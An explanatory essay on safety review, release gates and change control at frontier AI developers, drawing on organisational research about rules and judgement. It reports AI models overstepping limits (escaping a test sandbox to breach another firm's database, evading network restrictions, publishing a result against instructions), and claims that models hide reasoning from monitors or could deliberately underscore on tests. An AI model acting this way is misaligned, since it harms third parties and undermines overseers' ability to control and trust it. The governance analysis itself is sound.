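# Safety procedure and speed of iteration inside AI developers

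## How AI developers review and release models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. A handful of companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each company trains a model in stages, lets its own staff use it, releases it to the public, and keeps changing it after release. At several points in this process, someone must decide whether the work may continue, and the company mostly makes those decisions itself. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks".

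A release gate is a point at which work cannot continue without approval from named people. It can come long before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Change control is the broader term for rules on who may alter a system, what review must come first and what record must be kept.

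### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

The company's safety framework largely determines what reviewers look for at a gate. This framework is a published policy that links what the company's models can do to the safeguards it must have. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found capability thresholds in nine of them, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight.

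OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is a typical example. A model reaches it if it can give a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) bars the release of such a model until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. One such safeguard might be a classifier, a smaller model that screens requests and blocks those about making pathogens. The higher "Critical" threshold covers abilities that could open new routes to severe harm. For models that reach it, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards even during development, whether or not the company plans a release.

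OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, describes how the company judges whether a model has crossed a threshold for a dangerous ability. The process starts with automated tests that serve as proxies for that ability. Some of these tests can help rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. Staff therefore also weigh evidence from expert testers and outside evaluators, and reach what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment". OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when staff could not rule it out.

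California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but developers set the thresholds in it themselves. They also have no settled body of practice to copy. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found that there is no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI, and that safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management.

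### From pretraining to public release

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text and other data from a very large set of examples. Before the run begins there is no model to test, so reviewers can examine only the plan: the data, the computing power, and the security of the machines that will hold the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which training adjusts). Once the run starts, they can test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The natural reviewers are the researchers running the job and the company's security staff. Few examples of a gate at this stage are public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports one from an Anthropic spokesperson, who said the company had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security.

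Reinforcement learning usually follows. The developer rewards the model for succeeding at tasks, many of which now involve running code or using other software. A model that can do these things can cause harm before it is released. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Neither of the versions involved was available to the public.

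Reviewers can inspect much more here than in pretraining, including the tasks, the scoring method, the sandbox (the sealed environment where the model runs) and the transcripts of what the model did. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises guidelines that OpenAI issued in September 2026. They include manual review of training data, tamper-proof storage of transcripts, and blocking thresholds tied to whether a model recognises that it is being tested.

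By November OpenAI also required any research job in which a model acts as an agent to have a link to an approved safety case, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A central service gives each job an identifier and checks its authorisation when the job requests output from a model. If the service fails, model output stops, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. The mechanism is strict, but the quality of the safety cases is harder to judge. In its September guidelines OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

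Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, before or without public release. It greatly increases the model's access. OpenAI's employees can let a model reach the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*). The company then relies less on the sandbox and more on monitoring and on alignment, the model's tendency to act as its developers intend. For Astra, its flagship model of autumn 2026, OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation before broader internal deployment. Lehane mentions this evaluation but doesn't say which tests it includes or what result a model needs to pass.

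Limited access can also serve as review. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model built to work alone for long periods. During this use, the model showed unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, strengthened the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access.

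By the time of public release, reviewers can examine a nearly finished model together with its filters and monitoring. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that developers combine automated tests with red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get past the safeguards, and that they increasingly run such tests throughout development. Before a release, OpenAI staff must document why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might stop holding. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A model can fail this review. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

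### Changes after release

A released model is part of a larger product, and the developer can change any part of it. Further training produces new weights, which amount to a new version of the model. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the developer gives a model before any user writes to it, and an employee can edit it in minutes. Tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter extend what the model can do without changing its weights. Safeguards also need adjusting as misuse changes. Those in OpenAI's account for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* include classifiers, rules, content review systems, and both manual and automated analysis.

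Small changes to a product can undermine an earlier approval of its model. OpenAI treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model may later do, because better prompting and surrounding software can draw out more. Suppose reviewers approved a model that could only answer questions, and six months later a product team lets it run code. The old test results no longer describe the product, even though the model's weights are the same.

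Changes to safeguards are also difficult because each one may both improve the product for users and reduce protection. After restoring access to its long-running model, OpenAI kept tuning the monitoring to cut unnecessary interruptions without weakening it. Developers have to test whether an adjustment achieves both, and somebody has to decide how much testing a minor adjustment needs. A reviewer can compare two versions of a system prompt line by line and still not know how the model's behaviour will differ.

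### What review costs and what it can prevent

Review takes days or weeks, while leading developers are often only months apart. After the Hugging Face breach in 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the stricter security standards caused significant costs and delays to research, and the added monitoring increased the computing power needed for the activity it covered by an estimated 20%. In September, after a model in training got round its network restrictions, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. A two-week pause is about 15% of a three-month lead. These were emergency measures, and an ordinary review should cause less delay,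 but ordinary reviews recur with every model and every substantial update.

A slow procedure also delays safety work. When OpenAI tightened its research environments, many jobs had to wait until engineers had moved them to secured systems, and the company prioritised safety and alignment research. Review can also delay fixes to a released product. If a new version corrects a dangerous fault, users keep the faulty version until the review ends. OpenAI drew another argument for moving quickly from its long-running model. No fixed set of tests anticipates every behaviour, so a developer that never lets anyone use a model will not learn how it fails in use.

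That argument is persuasive where failures are small, visible and reversible, but some failures are none of these. A company that can restore an earlier version of its own software still cannot recall stolen weights or undo a break-in at another firm. In the publication Transformer, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared such incidents to a new aircraft falling during a test flight onto people who were not passengers. Even mild incidents can have permanent effects. When OpenAI's long-running model published a research result against instructions, staff quickly withdrew the result, but outsiders had already seen the method and built on it.

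Visibility is the more contested condition. Anonymous sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give monitors a misleading account of it. This is hard for outsiders to check. If the claim is true, a period of internal use without apparent problems is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, which somewhat weakens the case for learning by use.

### Written rules, habits and authority

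People often say that a company has a safety procedure when they mean that it has a written rule, a habit of following the rule, or the authority to enforce it. A company can have any one of these without the others.

If OpenAI's monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. How this written rule works in practice depends partly on habit, such as what the teams do at three in the morning when the run is expensive, the last five alerts were false and someone asks for another ten minutes. It also depends on who has the final say if the head of the project objects, and who may restart the run. Control Room can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, which makes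 enforcement much easier, but someone must still make that decision.

Outsiders can read many of the developers' rules, but there is less evidence of what developers do in practice, and most of it comes from people with a grievance or a case to argue. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general alleged that the company's internal culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, citing some 80 alleged incidents of "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Employees at more than one frontier company told Mills that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks. Spokespeople for OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to new requirements and to delays the companies had accepted.

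Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an advisory group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership may reject. OpenAI could therefore release a model against the group's advice without breaking its written procedure.

### How little is public about internal deployment

When a developer releases a model publicly, customers use it, researchers probe it, and journalists report what goes wrong. Internal deployment produces no such signals. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that information about internal deployment comes out only when a company chooses to disclose it, and that legal duties apply mainly when a developer releases a system externally.

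Neither SB 53 nor the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies what information developers must give about internal deployment, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). SB 53 requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to submit quarterly summaries. The EU code asks developers to describe how they have used a model, including to build and evaluate other models. OpenAI's governance framework covers models the company has deployed externally, but covers internal ones only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

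Charnock and colleagues want developers to say how many employees have access to a model, how long it works without human direction, what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and which uses are forbidden. They are most concerned with models doing privileged work such as writing research code, generating training data or evaluating other models, because a faulty or compromised model could corrupt its successors. Because releasing a model does not make its internal work less sensitive, they include models that the public can also use. They accept that full publication could expose trade secrets or help an attacker, so they propose publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted outsiders.

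OpenAI has published more since that paper appeared in April 2026, much of it after the Hugging Face breach. It now says it monitors all internal deployments that use tools. The new material is useful, but it is the company's own description and covers safeguards far more than particular decisions to grant or widen access.

Independent access to AI developers' internal systems is beginning to produce findings. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues cite this example in favour of openness. In November 2026 OpenAI named four organisations as embedded assessors, with access that can include checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. The assignments that ITPro describes cover how models behave and how strong the tests and monitoring are, but not how OpenAI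 decides whether its staff may use a model.

The assessors may also find it hard to learn such things informally. Sydney Von Arx, a safety researcher, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that they have no access to internal Slack and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo Research, one of the four, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

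## What to fix by rule and what to leave to judgement

OpenAI lets software cut off research jobs when its authorisation service fails, but relies on staff to judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. A developer has to choose between a fixed rule and staff judgement for every gate it sets up. Researchers have studied the same choice in factories, banks, power stations and aircraft carriers, and some of their findings apply to companies that train models.

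### The Competing Values Framework

Much of the research on control and flexibility uses the Competing Values Framework, a scheme for describing what an organisation values. It goes back to *A Spatial Model of Effectiveness Criteria* (Quinn and Rohrbaugh, 1983), which asked panels of organisational theorists and researchers to judge the similarity of common criteria of effectiveness, such as productivity, stability and morale. Quinn and Rohrbaugh used the answers to build a map that places similar criteria close together. Its three dimensions are control against flexibility, internal against external focus, and means against ends. The map describes how scholars think about effectiveness, since the study did not observe any organisations at work.

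Cameron and Quinn later used two of the dimensions, control against flexibility and internal against external focus, to define four types of culture. *A Configurational Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Organizational Culture and Organizational Effectiveness* (Puppatz, Wang and Deller, 2023) describes them. A clan is flexible and internally focused, and relies on teamwork and open communication. An adhocracy is flexible and externally focused, and its members value creativity, autonomy and adaptation. A market culture is stable and externally focused, and its members plan rigorously and compete hard. A hierarchy is stable and internally focused, and its members believe that control and smooth processes make an organisation effective.

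Any placement of an AI developer's teams on these axes is a guess based on what the teams do, not on a survey of their members. Research teams look most like an adhocracy, because a researcher's standing depends on finding something new. Product teams have customers, launch dates and close rivals, which suggests a market culture. Security staff and the people who run release reviews need records, defined roles and predictability, as in a hierarchy. Safety research is harder to place, because people looking for failures that no existing test covers need both the freedom of an adhocracy and colleagues who will listen to bad news, which is more typical of a clan. A company that treats all safety work as hierarchy may miss new hazards even if it keeps excellent records.

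An organisation's values can also shift as it grows. Quinn and Cameron (1983), in *Organizational Life Cycles and Shifting Criteria of Effectiveness*, combined nine earlier models of how organisations develop. They proposed that organisations value innovation most when they are young, then cohesion, and later stability and control. They called their evidence preliminary. OpenAI's requirement that research jobs have an identifier and an approved safety case looks like a move towards control, although a security breach, and not just growth, prompted it.

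Cameron and Quinn's questionnaire, the Organizational Culture Assessment Instrument, has six headings, including leadership and what the organisation counts as success. Under each heading, respondents divide 100 points among four statements, one for each culture type, first for the organisation as it is and then for the organisation as it should be. Giving one type more points means giving another fewer, so the scoring makes the types look opposed even in an organisation that is strong in all four. Surveys that ask for a separate rating of each type avoid this problem. *Validation of the Organizational Culture Assessment Instrument* (Heritage, Pollock and Roberts, 2014) found mixed evidence for the questionnaire's validity. Ratings of current culture related to job satisfaction as expected for three of the four types, but ratings of ideal culture did not.

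### Culture and performance

*Organizational culture and organizational effectiveness* (Hartnell, Ou and Kinicki, 2011) pooled 84 studies with 94 independent samples to test whether each type of culture is associated with the results the framework predicts. It left hierarchy out of these tests because too few studies had measured it, as Boudreau explains in *Does your culture matter to your financial and operational performance*. That omission matters for questions about formal procedure, but a larger follow-up, *A meta-analytic test of organizational culture's association with elements of an organization's system* (Hartnell, Ou and colleagues, 2019), covered all four types.

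The table gives the main correlations from both, as reported in *Organisational culture and performance* (Barends and Rousseau, 2022), a review for the British professional body for human resources. A correlation of 1 means that two things rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

| Culture type | Innovation, subjective ratings (2011) | Profit, objective (2011) | Growth, objective (2011) | Innovation (2019) | Operations (2019) | Finance (2019) |
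|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clan | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Adhocracy | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Market | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Hierarchy | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

In the 2011 figures, market cultures had the strongest link with innovation, although the framework associates innovation with adhocracies. The link between culture and performance also depends heavily on how researchers measured performance. A correlation of 0.59 corresponds to about 35% of the variation in innovation ratings, whereas 0.14, the highest figure for objective profit, corresponds to about 2% of the variation in profit. Many studies asked the same managers about both culture and results, and managers who think well of one probably think well of the other.

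Hartnell, Ou and Kinicki also found that the supposedly competing cultures often occur together. They write, in a passage that Puppatz and colleagues quote, that the types "coexist and work together". For example, the trust typical of a clan might help a market culture respond to its customers. *Competing Values in Organizations*, a study of United States Air Force commands, also found units pursuing all four of the framework's values. Puppatz and colleagues looked for effective mixtures in 89 units of a financial company and 49 units of a fashion retailer. Several mixtures did equally well on the same outcome, but the successful mixtures only partly matched between the two companies.

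A larger data set gives some support to the idea that order and flexibility can reinforce each other. *Do consistent corporate cultures have better business performance?* (Kotrba, Gillespie and colleagues, 2012) uses survey answers from 88,879 people in 137 public companies. It defines consistency as shared values, agreement and good coordination, which is different from written procedure but roughly what a company hopes procedure will produce. Companies that were both consistent and adaptable did well on sales growth and on market value relative to book value. The interaction reversed for return on assets, where consistency helped less in more adaptable companies. Kotrba works for Denison Consulting, the firm behind the survey.

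The evidence on hierarchy is mixed. *Influence of organizational and national culture on new product performance* (Eisend, Evanschitzky and Gilliland, 2016) drew on 123 manuscripts and found that hierarchy had the weakest correlation with new-product performance, about 0.10 compared with 0.46 for market cultures. Hartnell and colleagues found a stronger link between hierarchy and innovation, and hierarchies matched market cultures in financial results. Formal procedure may go with somewhat less innovation, but these figures don't support the common complaint that it kills innovation.

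Barends and Rousseau conclude that any link between culture and performance is too weak to matter in practice. They also found no sound study of whether companies can deliberately change their culture. The correlations concern innovation, operations and money, so a developer can learn very little from them about accidents. A company that wants fewer dangerous mistakes would do better to work on particular decisions than to launch a culture-change programme.

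### Exploration and exploitation

James March described the underlying problem in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). An organisation can refine what it already knows how to do, which he called exploitation, or search for things it does not yet know, which he called exploration. Exploitation brings benefits sooner and more reliably, so an organisation that learns from its results tends to drift towards it, even when this harms the organisation in the long run.

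March illustrated the problem with a simulation. The world in his model has features whose true values are each +1 or −1. Every member of the organisation has a right, wrong or blank belief about each feature. The organisation also has an official code of beliefs, which starts blank. In each round, members adopt parts of the code with a certain probability, and the code moves towards the majority view of the members who get more features right than it does. Organisations whose members adopted the code slowly ended up with more accurate knowledge. When members adopted it quickly, everyone agreed before the code had absorbed what a few dissenters had got right. Some staff turnover helped these fast-learning organisations because newcomers brought different beliefs.

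A developer's safety framework is similar to the code in March's simulation. Staff who learn it thoroughly become good at catching the hazards it already covers. Somebody must still look for hazards it doesn't cover, as OpenAI found when its long-running model behaved in ways that the existing tests had missed. But in the simulation, errors do no harm while the organisation is learning. March's model therefore explains why a company needs dissenters and experiments, but doesn't help it decide how dangerous an experiment to allow.

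Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman proposed keeping the two kinds of work in separate units, each with its own processes and culture, coordinated by a single senior team. In *The Ambidextrous Organization* (2004) they examined 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation in 15 business units. More than 90% of the attempts that used this structure reached their goals, compared with about a quarter of those inside existing departments and none of those that relied on cross-functional or unsupported teams. The sample was small, and they judged success by how the new product did.

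Many AI developers already have something like this arrangement, giving their research division more freedom than their product division. It works for safety only if experiments stay inside the research division. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's database were not public products, so strict rules at the point of release could not have stopped them. The amount of procedure should therefore depend on what a model can reach, whichever division is running it. If the members of the senior team all made their careers in product, or all in research, they may settle every conflict the same way.

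### Procedures that help and procedures that constrain

A developer with separate units still has to decide what a good procedure looks like within each one. In *Two Types of Bureaucracy* (1996), Paul Adler and Bryan Borys argued that the type of rule matters more than the number of rules. An enabling procedure helps competent people do their work, as a good manual does. A coercive procedure is meant to force compliance from people its writers don't trust. Both types can be long and detailed.

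They took their criteria from the design of machines and software. A copier that shows the user where the paper has jammed is easier to live with than one that displays an error code and waits for a technician. Adler and Borys identified four features of enabling procedures:

- **Repair:** the people who use the procedure can fix it when it fails, and can propose improvements.
- **Internal transparency:** they can see the reason for each step.
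- **Global transparency:** they can see how their step affects the rest of the system.
- **Flexibility:** they can depart from the standard sequence when the situation calls for it, and have the information to do so sensibly.

Adler's best-known case is NUMMI, a car plant in California that General Motors and Toyota ran together from 1984. Work there was highly standardised, down to individual movements, but the workers timed the tasks and wrote the standards themselves, and they could propose changes. Many of them had worked for General Motors at the same site, which had been notorious for poor quality and absenteeism. Quality and productivity rose sharply at NUMMI, but the plant also had new managers, new job guarantees and a different production system, so we cannot attribute all of the improvement to the procedures.

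When an engineer's change fails a safety check at an AI developer, a coercive check returns a rejection and a form. An enabling one shows which test failed, the transcripts, the hazard the test is meant to catch, and who can correct the test if it is wrong. Engineers have less reason to get round a check like this, and the safety team hears about bad tests. Staff who cannot see what a form is for soon learn to fill it in without thinking, as safety researchers have documented in other industries.

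Yet a developer cannot make every procedure enabling. Adler and Borys assumed that staff and management share enough goals for help to be welcome. Some safety rules exist for when those goals diverge, for example when a project leader wants to keep an expensive run going after a monitor has flagged a security violation. Such a rule offers little protection if the project leader can adjust it to suit the situation. The company can still explain the reason for the rule and let staff challenge it afterwards, but the person under pressure should not be able to waive it at the time.

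### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s, Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts began to study organisations that ran dangerous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. They observed air traffic controllers, a power company and US Navy aircraft carriers. In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), La Porte and Paula Consolini described how the same people switched between patterns of authority. In ordinary conditions they followed rank and standard procedures. As the pace rose, seniority mattered less and decisions moved to whoever knew most about the immediate problem. They had also rehearsed a fixed division of duties for foreseeable emergencies.

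In this research, experts had wide discretion when the work was fast and complicated. When there was no time to think, such as during a fire on a flight deck, everyone followed a plan that the organisation had settled beforehand. People often leave out the second finding and summarise the research as advice to trust the experts in a crisis.

Rules can also protect discretion. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts reported in 1987 that the most junior sailor on a carrier's deck had the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations if they saw a danger, without asking a superior. The Navy fixed by rule who could stop the work and left the sailor to judge what was dangerous. A developer could give a night-shift engineer the same power over a training run.

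Karl Weick, in *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability* (1987), argued that organisations can delegate like this only if their members already share assumptions about what matters, learned through training and stories about past mistakes. But in March's simulation, organisations end up knowing less if they teach newcomers the official view quickly. An AI developer may therefore do best to standardise only some beliefs. Staff should agree on when to stop and whom to tell, but the company benefits if they disagree about what might go wrong.

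There is some evidence that shared values can guide staff in technology companies. For *Tech Ethics, Organizational Values, and Ethical Work* (2025), Maile, Brooks and colleagues interviewed 30 employees of five British digital businesses. The employees described values as useful when people believed in them and when they could point to colleagues acting on them. The study relied on what staff said about their own firms and did not measure their conduct. Strong values can also guide staff badly. Maile and colleagues cite Facebook's "move fast and break things" culture, which the former product manager Frances Haugen linked to the company's habit of putting profit ahead of ethical concerns.

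The Berkeley research has limits as a model for AI developers. The group chose organisations with good records and did not compare them systematically with similar ones that had failed. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examined American nuclear weapons operations, which also appeared to have a good record, and found close calls that official accounts had played down. Carrier crews also know their equipment well. La Porte and Consolini stressed that such organisations could not safely learn by trial and error where a mistake might be catastrophic. AI developers still learn much this way, because nobody can yet predict a new model's behaviour from its design. They can copy the carrier's division of authority, but they lack the knowledge on which the Navy built its procedures.

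### How specific a safety rule should be

A company that adopts a rule must decide how much the rule should specify. In 1998, Andrew Hale and Paul Swuste distinguished between rules that set a goal, rules that set a process for deciding, and rules that set an action. OpenAI uses all three. Its Preparedness Framework sets a goal by requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The advisory group's review before a release is a process rule, and Control Room's automatic stop is an action rule.

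Goals are the hardest of these to enforce. Two honest people can disagree about whether a safeguard sufficiently minimises a risk, and someone in a hurry can nearly always argue that it does. An action rule leaves less to argue about, but it depends on its writers having foreseen the situation. A ban on releasing any model that scores above 70% on a test would be easy to check, but it would be useless once a dangerous model could deliberately score 60%.

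Gudela Grote, a psychologist who has studied railways, aviation and medicine, links the choice between rules and judgement to uncertainty. In *Safety management in different high-risk domains* (2012), she argues that an organisation should consider how much uncertainty it faces, and how far it can reduce that uncertainty, before borrowing safety practices from another industry. Detailed action rules can keep predictable work predictable, but staff doing unpredictable work need goals and process rules, which coordinate what they do while leaving them room to respond. In later work, Grote adds that organisations sometimes benefit from more uncertainty, for example when a junior employee questions a plan everyone else considers settled.

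Hale and David Borys reviewed research on rule-following in *Working to Rule, or Working Safely?* (2013) and found two rival views. The first holds that experts work out the right method in advance, and any departure from it is an error or an offence. The second holds that no written rule covers every situation, so skilled workers must adapt rules as part of their job. Hale and Borys think an organisation needs something from both. They recommend that the people who will use a rule help to write it, that managers watch how the work is really done, and that frequent exceptions to a rule prompt a review of the rule as well as of the people who make them.

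Process rules seem to suit much of what AI developers do, because a company can often say who should look at a new model long before it can say what they will find. But people can complete every step of a process and learn nothing. A process rule works only if the process could plausibly end in a refusal and those involved know what evidence would lead to one.

### What surveys of software teams found

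Software companies have argued for years about whether a separate body should approve changes. The best-known evidence comes from DORA, a Google-owned research programme that surveys people who work in software. Respondents describe their team's practices and report how often the team releases changes, how long a change takes to reach users, how many changes cause a failure and how quickly the team recovers. The researchers recruit widely, partly through professional networks, and use statistical models to see which practices go with which results.

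DORA's 2019 report, as summarised in *Streamlining change approval*, found that approval by people outside the team, such as a senior manager or a change advisory board (a committee that reviews proposed changes), was associated with slower delivery. It found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failures. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reports that organisations with formal external approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers.

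DORA attributes the result to release size. When approval is slow, teams save up changes and release many at once. A large release is more likely to cause trouble, and staff take longer to find the change responsible. Managers may then respond by adding another approval, which makes the next release even larger. DORA recommends that a colleague review each change during development, with automated tests to catch faults early and monitoring to catch those that get through. Boards would still coordinate teams, help them improve their process and settle trade-offs such as speed to market against business risk. Teams also tended to perform better when the existing process was explained more clearly.

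Forrester's *The New Change Management* supports part of this. Its separate survey found no correlation between sending every change to a board and better availability or fewer failures, but effective change management in general was associated with much better availability.

Firmer data comes from *Implementing technology change* (2021), for which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, analysed records of more than a million changes that firms made in 2019. Overall, 1.6% of changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of those that firms had classed as major. Advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none that year. The FCA took this as a reason to doubt the boards' value, but the approval rate may also be high because teams prepare more carefully when they know that a board will review their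 work.

Firms that made small, frequent releases had better records in the FCA data, as DORA would predict. So did firms that had kept the same governance arrangements for more than a year. Frequent releases and stable oversight therefore seem compatible. Only 1.5% of emergency changes, which firms put through shortened checks, caused new incidents, slightly below the overall rate. This figure may understate their risk, since an incident was often already open when staff made the change, and any further trouble might not have counted as new.

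In DORA's 2024 survey, a 25% increase in a team's use of AI went with an estimated 1.5% fall in the speed and volume of software delivery and a 7.2% fall in its stability. The researchers suspected that AI tools led people to submit larger code changes. In the 2025 survey of almost 5,000 people, greater use of AI went with faster delivery but still with less stability. The 2025 report described AI as amplifying an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. AI developers rely heavily on their own models for programming, so their reviewers may have to check more code, in larger changes, than the teams in the 2019 survey did.

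### How far the software findings carry over

The DORA results are correlations between respondents' reports about their own teams. People who dislike their approval process may also rate their team's performance poorly. Companies also tend to impose approval boards on teams that have had failures. If boards go to the worst teams, and those teams then fail no more often than others, the boards may have helped, but the survey cannot distinguish this from the boards having no effect.

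The type of failure matters more. A web company that ships a fault can usually restore the previous version within minutes, and its change failure rate counts most faults equally. An AI developer cannot undo a theft of model weights by restoring an earlier version. Thefts like this are rare, so they barely affect an average failure rate, and a board that prevented one in ten years would look useless in DORA's data. An average can mislead even in ordinary software. In the FCA figures, changes caused 7.4% of customer-facing incidents but 24% of those that firms classed as high severity.

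DORA's alternative to a board also depends on tools that AI developers only partly have. The peer reviewer it recommends can often predict the effect of a code change by reading it, and automated tests then give a clear pass or fail. A reviewer reading a revised system prompt has much less evidence of what it will do. Monitoring works well for crashes and slow pages, but less well for a model that gives plausible, harmful advice to a small number of people, or one that behaves differently when it detects a test.

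The findings apply almost unchanged to the code of a chat application, its payment system or the servers that run a model. They apply partly to system prompts and filters, where a company can reverse a change but may not notice the harm it causes. They offer little guidance about whether a company should need outside approval to give a new model wider access or to release one with dangerous abilities.

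The point about large releases still holds in all these cases. If a developer's gate is so slow that staff combine new weights, a new prompt and a new tool in a single launch, nobody will know which change caused any bad behaviour that follows.

### A test for each decision

Before writing a rule, a developer can ask how reversible the harm is, how well it understands the hazard, how strong the pressure to bend the rule will be, and how fast conditions change. The answers affect different parts of the design, so the developer need not combine them into a single score.

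**How reversible is the harm?** Staff should ask what damage would remain after they restored the old version. The answer largely determines whether the work should wait for approval. Suppose a change has probability *p* of causing harm *H*, and a review would prevent a fraction *d* of that harm but cause a loss *C* through delay. The review is worth having if *p* × *d* × *H* is greater than *C*. Being able to revert quickly reduces *H* because the harm stops sooner. DORA's findings suggest that *d* is close to zero for ordinary software when outsiders review it. A developer can rarely measure any of these quantities for a frontier model, but writing them down exposes two common mistakes. One is to assume that *d* is high because the reviewers are senior. The other is to leave out of *C* the harm that users suffer while a safety fix waits for review.

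To check how well it understands the hazard in a change, a company can ask two competent people to list separately the ways the change could go wrong and a test for each. If the lists largely agree, the company can write an action rule and automate much of it. If they don't, a precise rule will cover the wrong things, and the company should instead set a process that specifies who reviews the change, what evidence they must see, and what happens if they cannot agree.

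The pressure to bend a rule depends on who would lose if the company decided not to go ahead, and whether those people make the decision. Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger launch shows how capable engineers can come to accept a known fault by small steps. Where the pressure is strong, the company should decide in advance or give the decision to someone who does not gain from going ahead. Past exceptions are evidence of this pressure. A rule that managers waived in four of its last five uses has stopped working, whatever the reason for each waiver.

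A rule that relies on fast-changing details, such as a particular test, tool or score, may be out of date within months, while a rule about who can stop a run may last for years. The company can keep the lasting rules in its main policy and put the details in an annex that specialists are allowed to update. It should not rewrite everything each quarter, because people need time to learn a procedure. That may be one reason firms with longer-standing governance did better in the FCA review.

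The table applies the test to five decisions. The entries are judgements, and a company with better monitoring or a more capable model might answer differently.

| Decision | Reversible? | Hazard understood? | Pressure | Pace of change | Fix by rule | Leave to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a chat app's layout | Yes | Well | Low | Slow | Peer review and automated tests | Almost everything else |
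| Editing a system prompt | Mostly | Partly | Moderate | Fast | Which tests to run, a second reader, a way back | The wording, and any extra tests |
| Responding to a security alert in a training run | Often not | Partly | High | Fast | Pause by default, with a time limit for showing that the alert is false | The diagnosis |
| Giving staff a new model with internet access | Often not | Poorly | High | Fast | Approval from outside the project, with monitoring switched on first | Whether the evidence is good enough |
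| Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold | Not after a harmful release | Poorly | High | Fast | The minimum evidence, and treating doubt as a yes | How to weigh conflicting results |

In the last three rows, the answers appear to conflict. High pressure and irreversible harm favour firm rules, while poor understanding and rapid change favour discretion. The developer can accommodate both by setting the default action and the decision-maker by rule and leaving the technical question to judgement. An engineer who receives an alert at three in the morning then needs skill to work out what the model did, but does not have to decide whether a pause is worth the delay.

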